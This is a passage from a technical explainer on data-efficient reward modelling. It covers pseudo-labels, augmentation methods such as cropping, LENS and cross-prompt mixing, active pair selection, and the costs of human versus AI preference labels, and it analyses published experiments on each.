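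The second condition is that the model is highly accurate when it is confident, including on the kinds of outputs the policy will produce. A developer can check this by holding back some true labels from training. In the example with 1,000 labels, suppose the developer holds back 200 and the model is confident about 80 of them. If it is right on 72 of those 80, its confident pseudo-labels are about 90% accurate, with a standard error of 3.4 points.

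If the eight mistakes are spread across all kinds of pairs, more pseudo-labels should help average them out. But suppose the shorter answer is better in 20 of the 80 pairs, and all eight mistakes are among those 20. The pseudo-labels are then 100% accurate when the longer answer is better and 60% accurate when it is not, and retraining on thousands of them will strengthen the preference for length. Raising the threshold may not remove such errors, because the model already assigns them high confidence. The developer needs true labels on more pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

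## Trials of data augmentation: when altered copies help and when they harm

Data augmentation takes a pair that already has a label, alters one or both outputs, and reuses the label. Someone who preferred one video of a walking robot to another would probably still prefer it if both videos started a second later, so a developer can add the shortened pair to the training set without asking again. The reused label is a real judgement, whereas a pseudo-label is a model's prediction. But the copy adds no new judgement, only the *invariance assumption* that the alteration leaves the preference unchanged.

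### How many labels the copies are worth

Copies of one label share its faults. If the labeler picked the wrong answer, every copy repeats the mistake. Suppose there are n labels with k copies each, and the errors in any two copies of the same label have correlation ρ. The average of k such measurements has (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times the variance of a single one, so the whole set is worth

nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

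independent labels. With 100 labels, ten copies of each and a correlation of 0.9, that is 1,000/9.1, or about 110. Making a thousand copies of each would bring the total only to 111, because the formula can never exceed n/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, ten copies of each would count as 182 labels. Exact copies have a correlation of 1 and add nothing, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that extra passes over the same 2,000 comparisons barely helped.

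The formula covers only the averaging out of errors, but copies can also train a reward model to ignore certain features. In the weighted-sum theory, the number of labels needed is proportional to the number of features, so copies that correctly rule out half the features help as much as doubling the labels. If people do care about one of those features, the copies train the model to ignore it wrongly, and more copies reinforce the error.

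### Cropping clips of robot behaviour

Park and colleagues introduced *temporal cropping* as part of SURF, alongside its pseudo-labels. It works as follows:

1. Take a labelled pair of clips, each 60 steps long.
2. Draw a new length at random, between 45 and 55 steps.
3. Draw a random starting point for each clip and cut both clips to the new length.
4. Train on the shortened pair with the original label.

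The two cropped clips can start at different points but must be the same length, because a clip's score is the sum of the rewards for its steps. One labelled pair gives about 1,400 different cropped pairs. These are far from independent, since any two 45-step crops of a 60-step clip share at least 30 steps.

The team compared cropping with two other alterations on Walker-walk, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk. A program supplied 100 labels. Cropping helped most. Scaling the states, which multiplies the numbers describing the robot's position and motion by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, helped less. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the agent perform worse than it did with no augmentation.

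Park and colleagues suggest that the noisy inputs may be to blame. A more specific explanation is that noise can break the invariance assumption. Cropping leaves the remaining states unchanged, and scaling changes each number by at most 20%, but noise of a fixed size can far exceed a number that is normally small. A clip of a robot walking well may then describe a robot falling over, yet still be labelled as the preferred clip.

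Combining cropping with either of the other alterations brought no further gain. Varying the crop length more widely helped up to a point. A range of 20 steps either way did slightly worse than 10, but still better than no cropping. Cropping also improved results on a window-opening task with 400 labels and a hammering task with 10,000, so its benefit was not limited to very small label sets.

Cropping is safest when rewards arrive steadily, as they do in walking. Suppose that clip A earns 10 at step 48 of 50 and nothing at any other step, while clip B earns 0.1 at every step. A's total is 10 and B's is 5, so A is labeled the better clip. If both are cropped to the first 40 steps, A earns 0 and B earns 4. B is now better, but the cropped copy still has the label favoring A. A 40-step crop can start at any of 11 points, and only the last three include step 48, so 73% of random 40-step crops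 of this pair have the wrong label. Crops of at least 48 steps always include A's reward.

The wrong copies train the reward model to score A's first 40 steps above B's. This may even help if those steps show a robot arm reaching for the window handle, because the agent is rewarded for a move that leads to success, but if they show the arm idle, the agent learns to do nothing.

### Synthetic answers in a model's embedding space

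Cropping suits text poorly, because cutting an answer short can remove its conclusion. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, instead altered the *embedding* of each answer, the list of numbers with which a language model represents it internally. Their method, LENS, never writes any new text. It makes pairs in five steps:

1. A language model with 8 billion parameters reads each prompt and answer, and LENS records the 4,096 numbers in its last layer.
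2. A small network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress these to 16 numbers and to reconstruct the original 4,096 from them. Its training also pushes the compressed versions of winning and losing answers apart.
3. LENS adds a little random noise to the 16 numbers and keeps the most plausible results.
4. The autoencoder expands each result back to 4,096 numbers, which gives a synthetic answer.
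5. LENS pairs real and synthetic winners with real and synthetic losers.

A small reward model then learns to score embeddings from all these pairs. The invariance assumption here is that a short move in the compressed space does not reverse a preference. Tao and colleagues proved that the true score gap between a synthetic winner and loser is at least the original gap minus an amount that grows with the noise and the autoencoder's reconstruction error. As a check, they scored pairs with a reward model trained on 100,000 labels. The average gap shrank from 2.86 to 2.64, and 93.9% of the pairs kept their order.

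In the main experiment they started from 1,000 labels. Each reward model picked the best of 16 answers, and a separate gold model scored the picks. These are the gold scores on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, for training sets expanded to two, four and eight times their original size:

| Method | No synthesis | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text, whole model trained | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
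| New text, small reward model on embeddings | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.73 |
| Noise added directly to the embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| Embeddings drawn from a normal distribution | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.12 | 0.94 |
| LENS | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 |

LENS outperformed text-based synthesis at every size. The same was true on summaries of Reddit posts, where LENS scored 1.48 with eightfold expansion and the best text method scored 1.23. Generating the pairs took 0.2 hours with LENS and 3.6 hours with text-based synthesis.

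The text methods in the table relied on far more labels than LENS did. A language model wrote their new answers, and a reward model trained on more than 100,000 human comparisons ranked them. LENS outperformed them with a hundredth of that preference data, a surprising result that another team should try to replicate. The scores also come from a gold model, and people might disagree with its judgments.

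The advantage carried over to fine-tuning. Tao and colleagues used two reward models, one trained with LENS and one with text augmentation, both at fourfold expansion, to select the best of 16 answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. They then fine-tuned a language model on each set of selected answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the LENS version won 61% of comparisons with the text version.

Much of the gain seems to come from the autoencoder learning what separates winning answers from losing ones, rather than just from adding slightly altered copies. The autoencoder has separate final layers for compressing winners and losers, so it uses the label when it represents an answer. When the team made it treat both kinds of answer identically, the gold score at fourfold expansion fell from 1.96 to 1.47, barely above the 1.43 without synthesis. The autoencoder could exaggerate a false cue in the original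 labels as easily as a true one, and the experiments do not test for that.

### Copies that break a false cue

Augmentation can also target a cue that a developer already distrusts. In the invented example of the news site, readers chose the longer summary in 31 of 40 pairs. The site could copy those 31 pairs and pad each losing summary with sentences that add no information until it is longer than the winner. Padding should not make a losing summary better than the winner, so the labels still hold. The longer summary then wins only 31 of 71 pairs, and a reward model can no longer do well by counting words. The copies overcorrect slightly, since the shorter summary wins 56% of the time.

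Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied this idea to five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and *sycophancy*, which is excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, they took pairs in which neither answer had it, used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, and kept the label. To measure the effect, they collected human votes on 100 test pairs per feature, each containing two versions of an answer that differed mainly in that feature.

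Fine-tuning on the altered pairs reduced the reward models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% of test pairs and barely changed their average RewardBench score. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. With 100 test pairs, a single model's rate near 40% has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than sampling error.

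Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The original reward models favored lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often than people did. Training on the altered pairs still made the models favor both less, because every such pair penalizes the feature. The method therefore needs human votes on altered pairs before training, to check whether the reward model overvalues the feature.

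Removing one false cue can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* demonstrates this with a different remedy for the same bias, a length penalty during reinforcement learning. The policy's answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a multiple-choice test would not have revealed the harm. The paper also reviews 30 published remedies for such biases and concludes that none had enough evidence to show that it removed one bias without creating another.

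### Pairs mixed across prompts

A developer can also weaken false cues without naming them. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, combined each labelled pair with the answers to two other prompts, chosen at random. For the question about the blue sky, the six available answers might include a pancake recipe with bold headings. Two rules then supply the labels:

- An answer written for the prompt beats any answer written for another prompt.
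- Two answers written for other prompts tie.

Each original pair yields 14 new ones. The first rule decides eight of them, and the other six are ties. An answer taken from another prompt loses however long or well formatted it is, so length and formatting stop predicting the winner. The longer answer won about 60% of the time in the original data. It should win about half the time in these eight pairs, lowering the overall rate to about 51%.

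The rules assume that even the losing answer to a prompt is acceptable. That assumption can be false for safety data. If the losing answer explains how to build a bomb, it still ranks above the pancake recipe.

Most mixed pairs are also too easy to be very useful for training, since the reward model only has to detect that one response is off topic. Liu and colleagues generated 9.8 million mixed pairs from 700,000 comparisons. They ran an ordinary reward model on half of the mixed pairs and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This left about 1.7 million pairs, roughly a third of those checked.

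The new reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on Chat Hard, the category with attractive wrong answers, and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, despite the flaw in the rule. It fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning and from 97.8% to 96.5% on ordinary chat. Liu and colleagues suggest that false cues matter less in mathematics and code, so augmentation would have little to fix there. That explains a lack of improvement better than a loss of four points. Another possibility is that training on the mixed pairs teaches the model to prefer answers that stay on topic, and a wrong solution to a mathematical problem usually does.

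Policies improved too. In best-of-64 sampling, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%, and the average answer shrank from about 3,000 characters to 1,770. For DPO policies trained on labels from the two reward models, the corrected win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, but the uncorrected rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%. Much of the DPO gain therefore came from giving similarly attractive answers in fewer words. ODIN, an existing method that removes only the effect of length, reached a corrected win rate of 48.3%. Leaving out the ties lowered performance by less than one point.

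*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that mixing answers across prompts is effective. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one quality at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version, and to treat the same two answers as tied when they appear under an unrelated prompt. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4 points, and accuracy on reasoning by up to 7.2, so augmentation does not always hurt reasoning. However, the language model itself judges which version is better, so these pairs are closer to AI labels than to copies of human ones.

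### Paraphrases

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) showed that leading reward models are badly inconsistent when answers are reworded, even though two answers with the same meaning should be about equally good. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the correct answer always appears in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

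To fix this, they had a language model paraphrase every answer in HelpSteer2, where annotators score answers individually, and tried two ways of using the result. Plain augmentation trains the reward model to give each paraphrase the human score of the original. A *consistency penalty* instead adds

α × (score of the original − score of the paraphrase)²

to the loss, with α set to 10. This term contains no human score, so in principle it could also apply to answers that nobody has judged.

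The table gives accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs, then on versions altered in 28 ways, including typos, added punctuation and misleading comments in code:

| Category | Ordinary training | Paraphrases as extra data | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
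| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Both methods made the reward model less sensitive to alterations, including kinds it had never trained on. They also lowered its accuracy on the original pairs in every category, by up to 4.8 points for plain augmentation and 5.7 for the penalty. In the safety category, ordinary training gave the highest accuracy even on the altered pairs. Wu and colleagues note that HelpSteer2 contains no explicit safety examples.

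They treat accuracy on the altered pairs as the better guide to quality, because a model can score well on the original benchmark by using shortcuts such as the box. But some of the lost accuracy may reflect a real decline in quality. A reward model could satisfy the consistency penalty perfectly by giving every answer the same score, so a strong penalty also shrinks score differences that matter. A paraphrase can also spoil an answer whose exact wording matters, such as a poem or a legal definition.

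The trade seems to have been worthwhile for choosing outputs. One reward model was trained with the consistency penalty and the other with ordinary training, and each picked either the best of 64 answers or answers for fine-tuning. In every setting, an AI judge preferred the penalty model's results more often than the ordinary model's, with a highest win rate of 59%. The team tested only the penalty this way, so it is unclear whether plain paraphrase augmentation would also improve a policy.

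### More copies or more labels

Tao and colleagues come closest to varying the number of labels and the amount of synthesis together. They tried several amounts of synthesis with 1,000 labels, and several label counts between 100 and 50,000 with fourfold expansion. They did not try different amounts of synthesis at each label count, so their results don't show how the best number of copies changes as the number of labels grows.

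With 1,000 labels, LENS soon gave diminishing returns on the Reddit summaries. The gold score rose from 0.78 to 1.25 with twofold expansion, 1.44 with fourfold and 1.48 with eightfold, but the last gain was smaller than the variation between runs. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, the score was still rising at eightfold. Adding more copies did more damage when the copies were poor, as with embeddings drawn from a normal distribution. The amount of noise also mattered, with gold scores of 1.63 for too little, 1.96 for a moderate amount and 1.51 for too much.

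Fourfold expansion helped at every label count. With 100 labels, it raised the gold score from 0.68 to 0.93. Without synthesis, 1,000 labels gave 1.43, so if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the label count, 0.93 corresponds to roughly 215 real labels. In the formula for correlated copies, that implies a correlation of about 0.3. With 1,000 labels, expansion raised the score from 1.43 to 1.94, which would correspond to nearly 5,000 real labels on the same trend. Fully independent copies would be worth only 4,000, so averaging out errors cannot explain a gain that large. Either the autoencoder contributes something else or the experiment overstates its benefit.

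The theory in *Limited Preference Data?* treats every copy as an independent label and concludes that synthesis is sure to help once there are at least 66 original labels. But with the constants that Tao and colleagues estimated, the inequality in the proof holds only below 66 labels, because the error from too few labels shrinks faster than the error from imperfect copies as labels accumulate. By this reasoning, synthesis should become less useful as the label set grows and could eventually do harm, although the experiments found a benefit even at 50,000 labels.

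A developer can test the invariance assumption directly with a few hundred new labels. Suppose labelers judge 200 of the original pairs again and agree with the old labels 73% of the time, then judge altered copies of 200 pairs. If they agree with the reused labels 72% of the time, the alteration looks safe. If they agree only 60% of the time, the alteration is changing preferences. The difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 5 points, so this test would catch a bad alteration but miss a slightly harmful one.

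## Comparisons at a fixed labelling budget: selected pairs, AI labels and human labels

Pseudo-labels and altered copies get more use out of the labels a developer already has. A developer who can pay for new labels can economize in two other ways. One is *active selection*, which means labelling the pairs expected to improve the reward model most. The other is buying AI labels, which cost a cent or two per pair. Both methods can introduce new errors.

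### Choosing the next pair

Suppose a reward model adds up two features of an answer, correctness and politeness. Earlier labels have given correctness a weight of 2. None of them bore on politeness, whose weight is still 0. The developer can pay for two more labels and has four candidate pairs:

| Pair | Difference in correctness | Difference in politeness | Predicted preference | Information from one label |
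|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 55% | 0.0025, about correctness |
| B | 1 | 0 | 88% | 0.105, about correctness |
| C | 5 | 0 | 99.995% | 0.001, about correctness |
| D | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.25, about politeness |

*Uncertainty sampling* picks the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50%, which here are D and A. D is a sensible choice because politeness hasn't been tested yet, but A is a poor one because its two answers are nearly identical, so labelers would split almost evenly whether the true weight was 1 or 3.

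The last column gives the *Fisher information*, a measure of how much a label narrows down a weight. In this model it is

(difference in the feature)² × p(1 − p),

where p is the predicted probability. The variance of the estimated weight is roughly one divided by the total information, so one label on a pair like B is worth 42 on pairs like A. C has the largest difference, but almost everyone would choose the same answer for any weight above 1. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare such pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a newcomer, which reveals little about either player.

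With several features, the information forms a matrix. *D-optimal design* picks the set of pairs whose matrix has the largest determinant. For B and D, the determinant is 0.105 × 0.25, or about 0.026. For two pairs like B, it is zero because neither gives information about politeness, so the rule picks B and D.

A third approach uses several plausible reward models, such as an ensemble. *Information gain* is the uncertainty of their average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual models. If half the models give one answer a 95% chance of being preferred and half give it 5%, the average prediction is 50%. That average has one bit of uncertainty and each model has 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits. If every model gives 50%, the gain is zero because each model also has one bit of uncertainty. Uncertainty sampling would rate these two pairs equally.

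Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for selecting pairs, including D-optimal design applied to the last layer of neural reward models. In each round, they used each rule to select between 125 and 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates, drawn from 500 prompts with ten answers each, and a gold reward model labelled the selected pairs. Reward models trained on pairs selected by two versions of D-optimal design ranked new answers most accurately, gave the best results in best-of-500 sampling, and varied least between runs. Both versions worked better with small batches, which allowed more frequent updates to the reward model.

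All the rules became more efficient when they could pair answers to different prompts. That gain may not hold with human labelers. A gold model scores each answer separately, so it can compare an explanation of the sky's color with a pancake recipe, but people might find that comparison meaningless. D-optimal design also depends on the features it is given. If no feature distinguishes a sound argument from a confident one, the rule cannot deliberately select pairs that would separate them.

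### A guarantee that adapts to the pairs

D-optimal design can waste labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. Suppose the estimated reward gap is 3, give or take 2, for one pair of answers and 0.2, give or take 0.5, for another. The first gap is known less precisely but is almost certainly positive, while the second could be negative.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore subtract the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error and label the pair with the largest result. The first pair gets 2 − 3 = −1 and the second gets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the second goes to the labelers. The goal is a reward model that, with high probability, picks the right winner in every pair of a fixed pool.

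They proved how many labels this can save in a simple case. There are d pairs, each with its own feature, and every true gap is 1 except for one small gap ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule that uses only the margin of error spreads its labels almost evenly and needs about d/ε² of them, while the new rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, these come to about 10,000 and 200 labels.

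The example also shows a weakness in the goal, because half of the 200 labels go to settling a choice that hardly matters. At a gap of 0.1, people prefer the better answer only 52.5% of the time, and a policy that gives the worse one loses just 0.1 points of reward. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's performance affects the final policy.

A second, more elaborate algorithm has a guarantee for any pool in which each score is a weighted sum of known features. The main term in its label count depends on the hardest pair to settle, the one with the most variance relative to its squared gap. Apart from logarithms and fixed constants, this term is at most a certain factor times a lower bound for all reliable methods. The factor grows with the largest true gap, from 2.8 at a gap of 3 to 19 at a gap of 5. After its main phase, the algorithm must collect new labels on all the pairs from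 that phase, because the proof does not hold if the final reward model learns from labels chosen in light of earlier ones.

On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the simpler rule gave more accurate reward models than five alternatives, on average over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. When the reward models picked the best of eight answers, the simpler rule's advantage was less certain, and some confidence intervals included zero.

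### Selection for policies and for reward models

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open language models answer each of about 60,000 prompts. A selection rule chose two of the 30 answers to each prompt, and an AI judge picked the better one. An ensemble-based reward model, updated after every batch, supplied the reward estimates and uncertainties that some rules need. To test both uses of preference data, the team then trained a new reward model and a DPO policy on each finished dataset.

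The table gives gains in percentage points over the untrained starting model. The policy column averages four benchmarks, and the reward model column is RewardBench 2:

| The two answers chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two that are likely to be the best (DTS) | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
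| Best and worst according to the judge (MaxMin) | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| A large model's and a small model's (DeltaQwen) | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |

The team treats differences below 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models as noise. Selecting pairs with a wide gap in quality produced much better policies than random selection did. Selecting pairs with high uncertainty or two excellent answers did worse than random selection. These results seem to conflict with the case for close pairs because the aims differ. A reward model that must order every pair eventually has to learn to order the close ones. DPO, however, may make an excellent answer less likely if it lost to another excellent one.

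Random selection was competitive for reward models, matching InfoMax within the noise and scoring 6 points below the best rule. Melikidze and colleagues infer that reward models benefit more from variety than from a wide quality gap between the two responses in a pair. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs, but reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection.

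DeltaQwen uses no labels. It pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and counts the larger model's answer as the winner. It gave the best DPO policies in the table, mainly because of one chat benchmark, but did much worse with two other training methods, IPO and SimPO. Its reward models were the worst, which the team blames on the lack of variety in the pairs. A reward model can fit such data by recognizing which of the two models wrote an answer, but that is little use for comparing answers of similar origin.

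The selection rules save labels but require more computation, since 30 models answer every prompt. With prompts from Skywork, a collection curated for reward modelling, the selected pairs produced worse reward models than the original pairs. Since every label came from an AI judge, the experiment does not capture the inconsistency of human labellers.

### Sixty labels on simulated robots

Selection ought to matter most when labels are very scarce. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) trained reward models for 12 simulated control tasks on eight initial labels and 60 more. A program supplied the labels, 5% to 15% of which were wrong. Its method, PreferenceEKF, tracks a probability distribution over 200 combinations of the reward model's weights and updates it after each label. It then picks the pair with the highest information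 gain from a pool of 150,000.

PreferenceEKF did about as well with active selection as with random selection, with an average difference of 0.01 (p = 0.077) on a measure of how quickly the predictions improved. Active selection clearly helped an ensemble of five networks, improving the same measure by 0.12. Active selection did not help with dropout, which approximates an ensemble using less computation.

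With active selection, PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble by 0.05. By subtraction, PreferenceEKF with random pairs would still beat the ensemble with selected pairs by about 0.04, so learning more from each label mattered more on these tasks than choosing the pairs well.

Zhou and Biyik also used the reward models from the five active methods to train policies on recorded behaviour. These policies performed similarly to one another, and as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. The comparison included no reward models trained on random pairs, so it can't show whether selecting pairs improved the policies.

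Active selection can miss errors shared by every member of an ensemble, such as a bias towards longer answers, and none of these experiments targets this problem. The selection rules rely on the current reward model's uncertainty, so they don't prioritise pairs that would expose a shared error. Labelling some random pairs as well gives the developer a chance to discover such errors.

### What $100 to $13,000 buys

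Most comparisons of human and AI labels use equal numbers of each. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, instead spent equal amounts of money. They priced a human label at $1.30 and an AI-labelled pair at 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summaries:

| Budget | Human labels | AI-labelled pairs, helpfulness | AI-labelled pairs, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
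| $400 | 307 | about 39,000 | about 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

The human labels came from existing datasets, including NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 for helpfulness and the 2020 comparisons of Reddit summaries. For the AI data, an 8-billion-parameter language model wrote the prompts and two answers to each. A 32-billion-parameter model then judged each pair 32 times, with the answers in random order, and the majority verdict became the label.

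The team fine-tuned each of three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on the preferred answers and then trained it on the pairs with DPO. A different judge model compared each trained model's answers with the preferred answers in a human-labelled test set of 2,048 prompts. The team ran every setting twice.

On helpfulness, most of the improvement from AI data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Policies trained on human labels from HelpSteer3 performed similarly to the untrained models at budgets up to $1,000. With 10,000 human labels, they beat the best AI-trained policy for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summaries, policies trained on human labels never matched those trained on AI data. The best Llama policy won 72% of comparisons when trained on AI data and 59% when trained on $13,000 of human data.

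Qwen started out as a fairly good summarizer, and a few human labels made it worse:

| Human labels | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 153 | $200 | 23% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 307 | $400 | 21% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 8,000 | $10,400 | 45% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Returning the model to its performance before training took about 6,000 labels, which cost $7,800. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that training on a small set damages an ability the model already has, and that improving on that ability takes more data. Olmo and Llama won almost no comparisons before training, so their win rates could not fall much.

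More AI data could also do harm. At the $1,000 level, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The team suggests tracking the number of such answers as a cheap warning sign that doesn't require a judge.

Mixing human labels with AI data did worse than the better single source in nearly every case. The team had a budget of $13,000 and spent 95% to 99% of it on human labels and the rest on AI data. Because AI data is cheap, even the 99% split has about 1.3 AI pairs for each human label on helpfulness. For Llama on summaries, mixtures scored 52% to 56%, below both the human and the AI result. A lack of data can't explain this, because the 99% split contained almost all of the human labels plus $130 of AI data. The two sources probably train the policy towards different kinds of answers.

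Human labels also varied in quality. Training on SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from Reddit scores, made all three models worse at helpfulness. Filtering it by topic and score did not fix this. Reddit votes were also the weakest of the three sources compared in *WorldPM*.

### How much of the difference comes from the labels

The human and AI data differed in their prompts and answers as well as in who labelled them, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labeller. Each policy was also first trained to imitate the preferred answers. In the AI data, those answers came from a model already trained to follow instructions, so a policy could improve by copying them even if the labels were useless. In the SSPO experiments, imitating extra answers without pseudo-labels accounted for nearly all of the gain over plain DPO. Comparing human and AI labels on the same pairs would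 isolate the labeller's effect.

The $1.30 price is an estimate from a 2022 project that spent at least $60,000 on about 40,000 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies. Prices between $1.00 and $1.60 lead to the same conclusions. On summaries, no price for human labels would change the conclusion, because Qwen with 12,000 human labels performed well below the level reached with AI data costing a few hundred dollars. On helpfulness, the conclusion does depend on price. If 10,000 human labels match AI data costing $400, they are the better purchase only below about 4 cents each.

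The price of AI labels excludes the cost of any human labels used to train the judge and the answer-writing model. The price could also have been lower, because over 98% of it paid for the judge's 32 votes on each pair. A single vote agreed with the majority about 92% of the time on helpfulness, and using just one would have cut the price to about 0.05 cents per pair.

The win rates come from a model, whose preferences may be closer to the labelling judge's than to people's. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, it agreed with two of the researchers 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On 50 summary comparisons, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 60% of the time. With only 50 comparisons per task, each rate has a standard error of about 6 points. The judge's instructions for summaries also treated faults in length or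 format as nearly disqualifying, so some of the gains there may reflect tidier output rather than better summaries.

### Why cheap labels stop helping

AI labels can give a more accurate estimate of people's preferences than human labels on a small budget, but a less accurate one on a larger budget. Suppose people prefer the answer with a bulleted list in 50% of some group of pairs, while an AI judge picks it in 60%. For $13, a developer gets 10 human labels or about 1,300 AI labels. The human estimate has a standard error of 16 points. The AI estimate is off by about 10 points but hardly varies, so it is usually closer. For $130, the developer gets 100 human labels, which reduces the standard error to 5 points and makes the human estimate the better one. Buying more AI labels would not reduce the AI judge's 10-point error.

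Human labels become more accurate than the AI judge beyond 25 labels, the point where their standard error equals the judge's 10-point bias. A reward model has to be trained on many such questions. If there were 400 separate ones, the threshold would be 10,000 labels, or $13,000. If the judge's bias were 2 points, it would take 25 times as many human labels to match it, because the standard error falls only with the square root of the label count. Better AI judges therefore save far more human labels, but only if their errors on the developer's own prompts are small.

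Pooling AI and human labels leaves much of the AI judge's bias in place. With 1.3 AI labels per human label, the combined estimate in this example is about 56%. The correction in *DeDPO* would instead use the human labels to cancel the bias. Banerjee and colleagues did not try this correction, though they suggest that small amounts of targeted human data might raise the limit on what AI data can achieve.

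### Human labels as a guide for AI labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, some with human labels and many without. Human annotators carefully checked a small part of these. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and run code to see whether it worked. The team used the resulting *gold* labels mainly to test reward models and to instruct AI judges.

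The first stage went through eight rounds and produced about a million pairs:

1. Train a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs.
2. Test it on the gold labels, and look for unchecked pairs similar to the ones it gets wrong or is unsure about.
3. Have several language models label these pairs, with similar gold pairs included in the prompt as examples, and combine their votes.

Step 2 adds up to eight similar pairs for each gold pair that the reward model gets wrong. It adds four if the model gives the right answer a 60% probability, and one if it gives 95%. Unlike selection by ensemble disagreement, this method actively selects pairs based on known mistakes, so it can find errors that the reward model is confident about, as long as a gold label exposes them.

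The second stage used no new human labels. The best reward model from the first stage, together with one trained only on human-verified labels, filtered tens of millions of further pairs. In total, 26 million of the 40 million pairs remained. A reward model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on them averaged 75.2 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. An 8-billion-parameter version from the same Qwen3 family averaged 79.3. Liu and colleagues report that both the human checking and the human examples given to the AI judges contributed to these results.

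The project shows that human labels can shape a dataset far larger than anyone could check by hand. It did not compare its costs with those of buying more human labels, so we can't tell how many labels the method saves. The weak point is the automatic second stage, which keeps a pair without further review when the reward model's confident prediction matches the existing label. As in self-training, a wrong label stays if the reward model has the same bias that produced it. The model trained only on human-verified labels can detect the mistake only if those labels include enough pairs that expose the bias.
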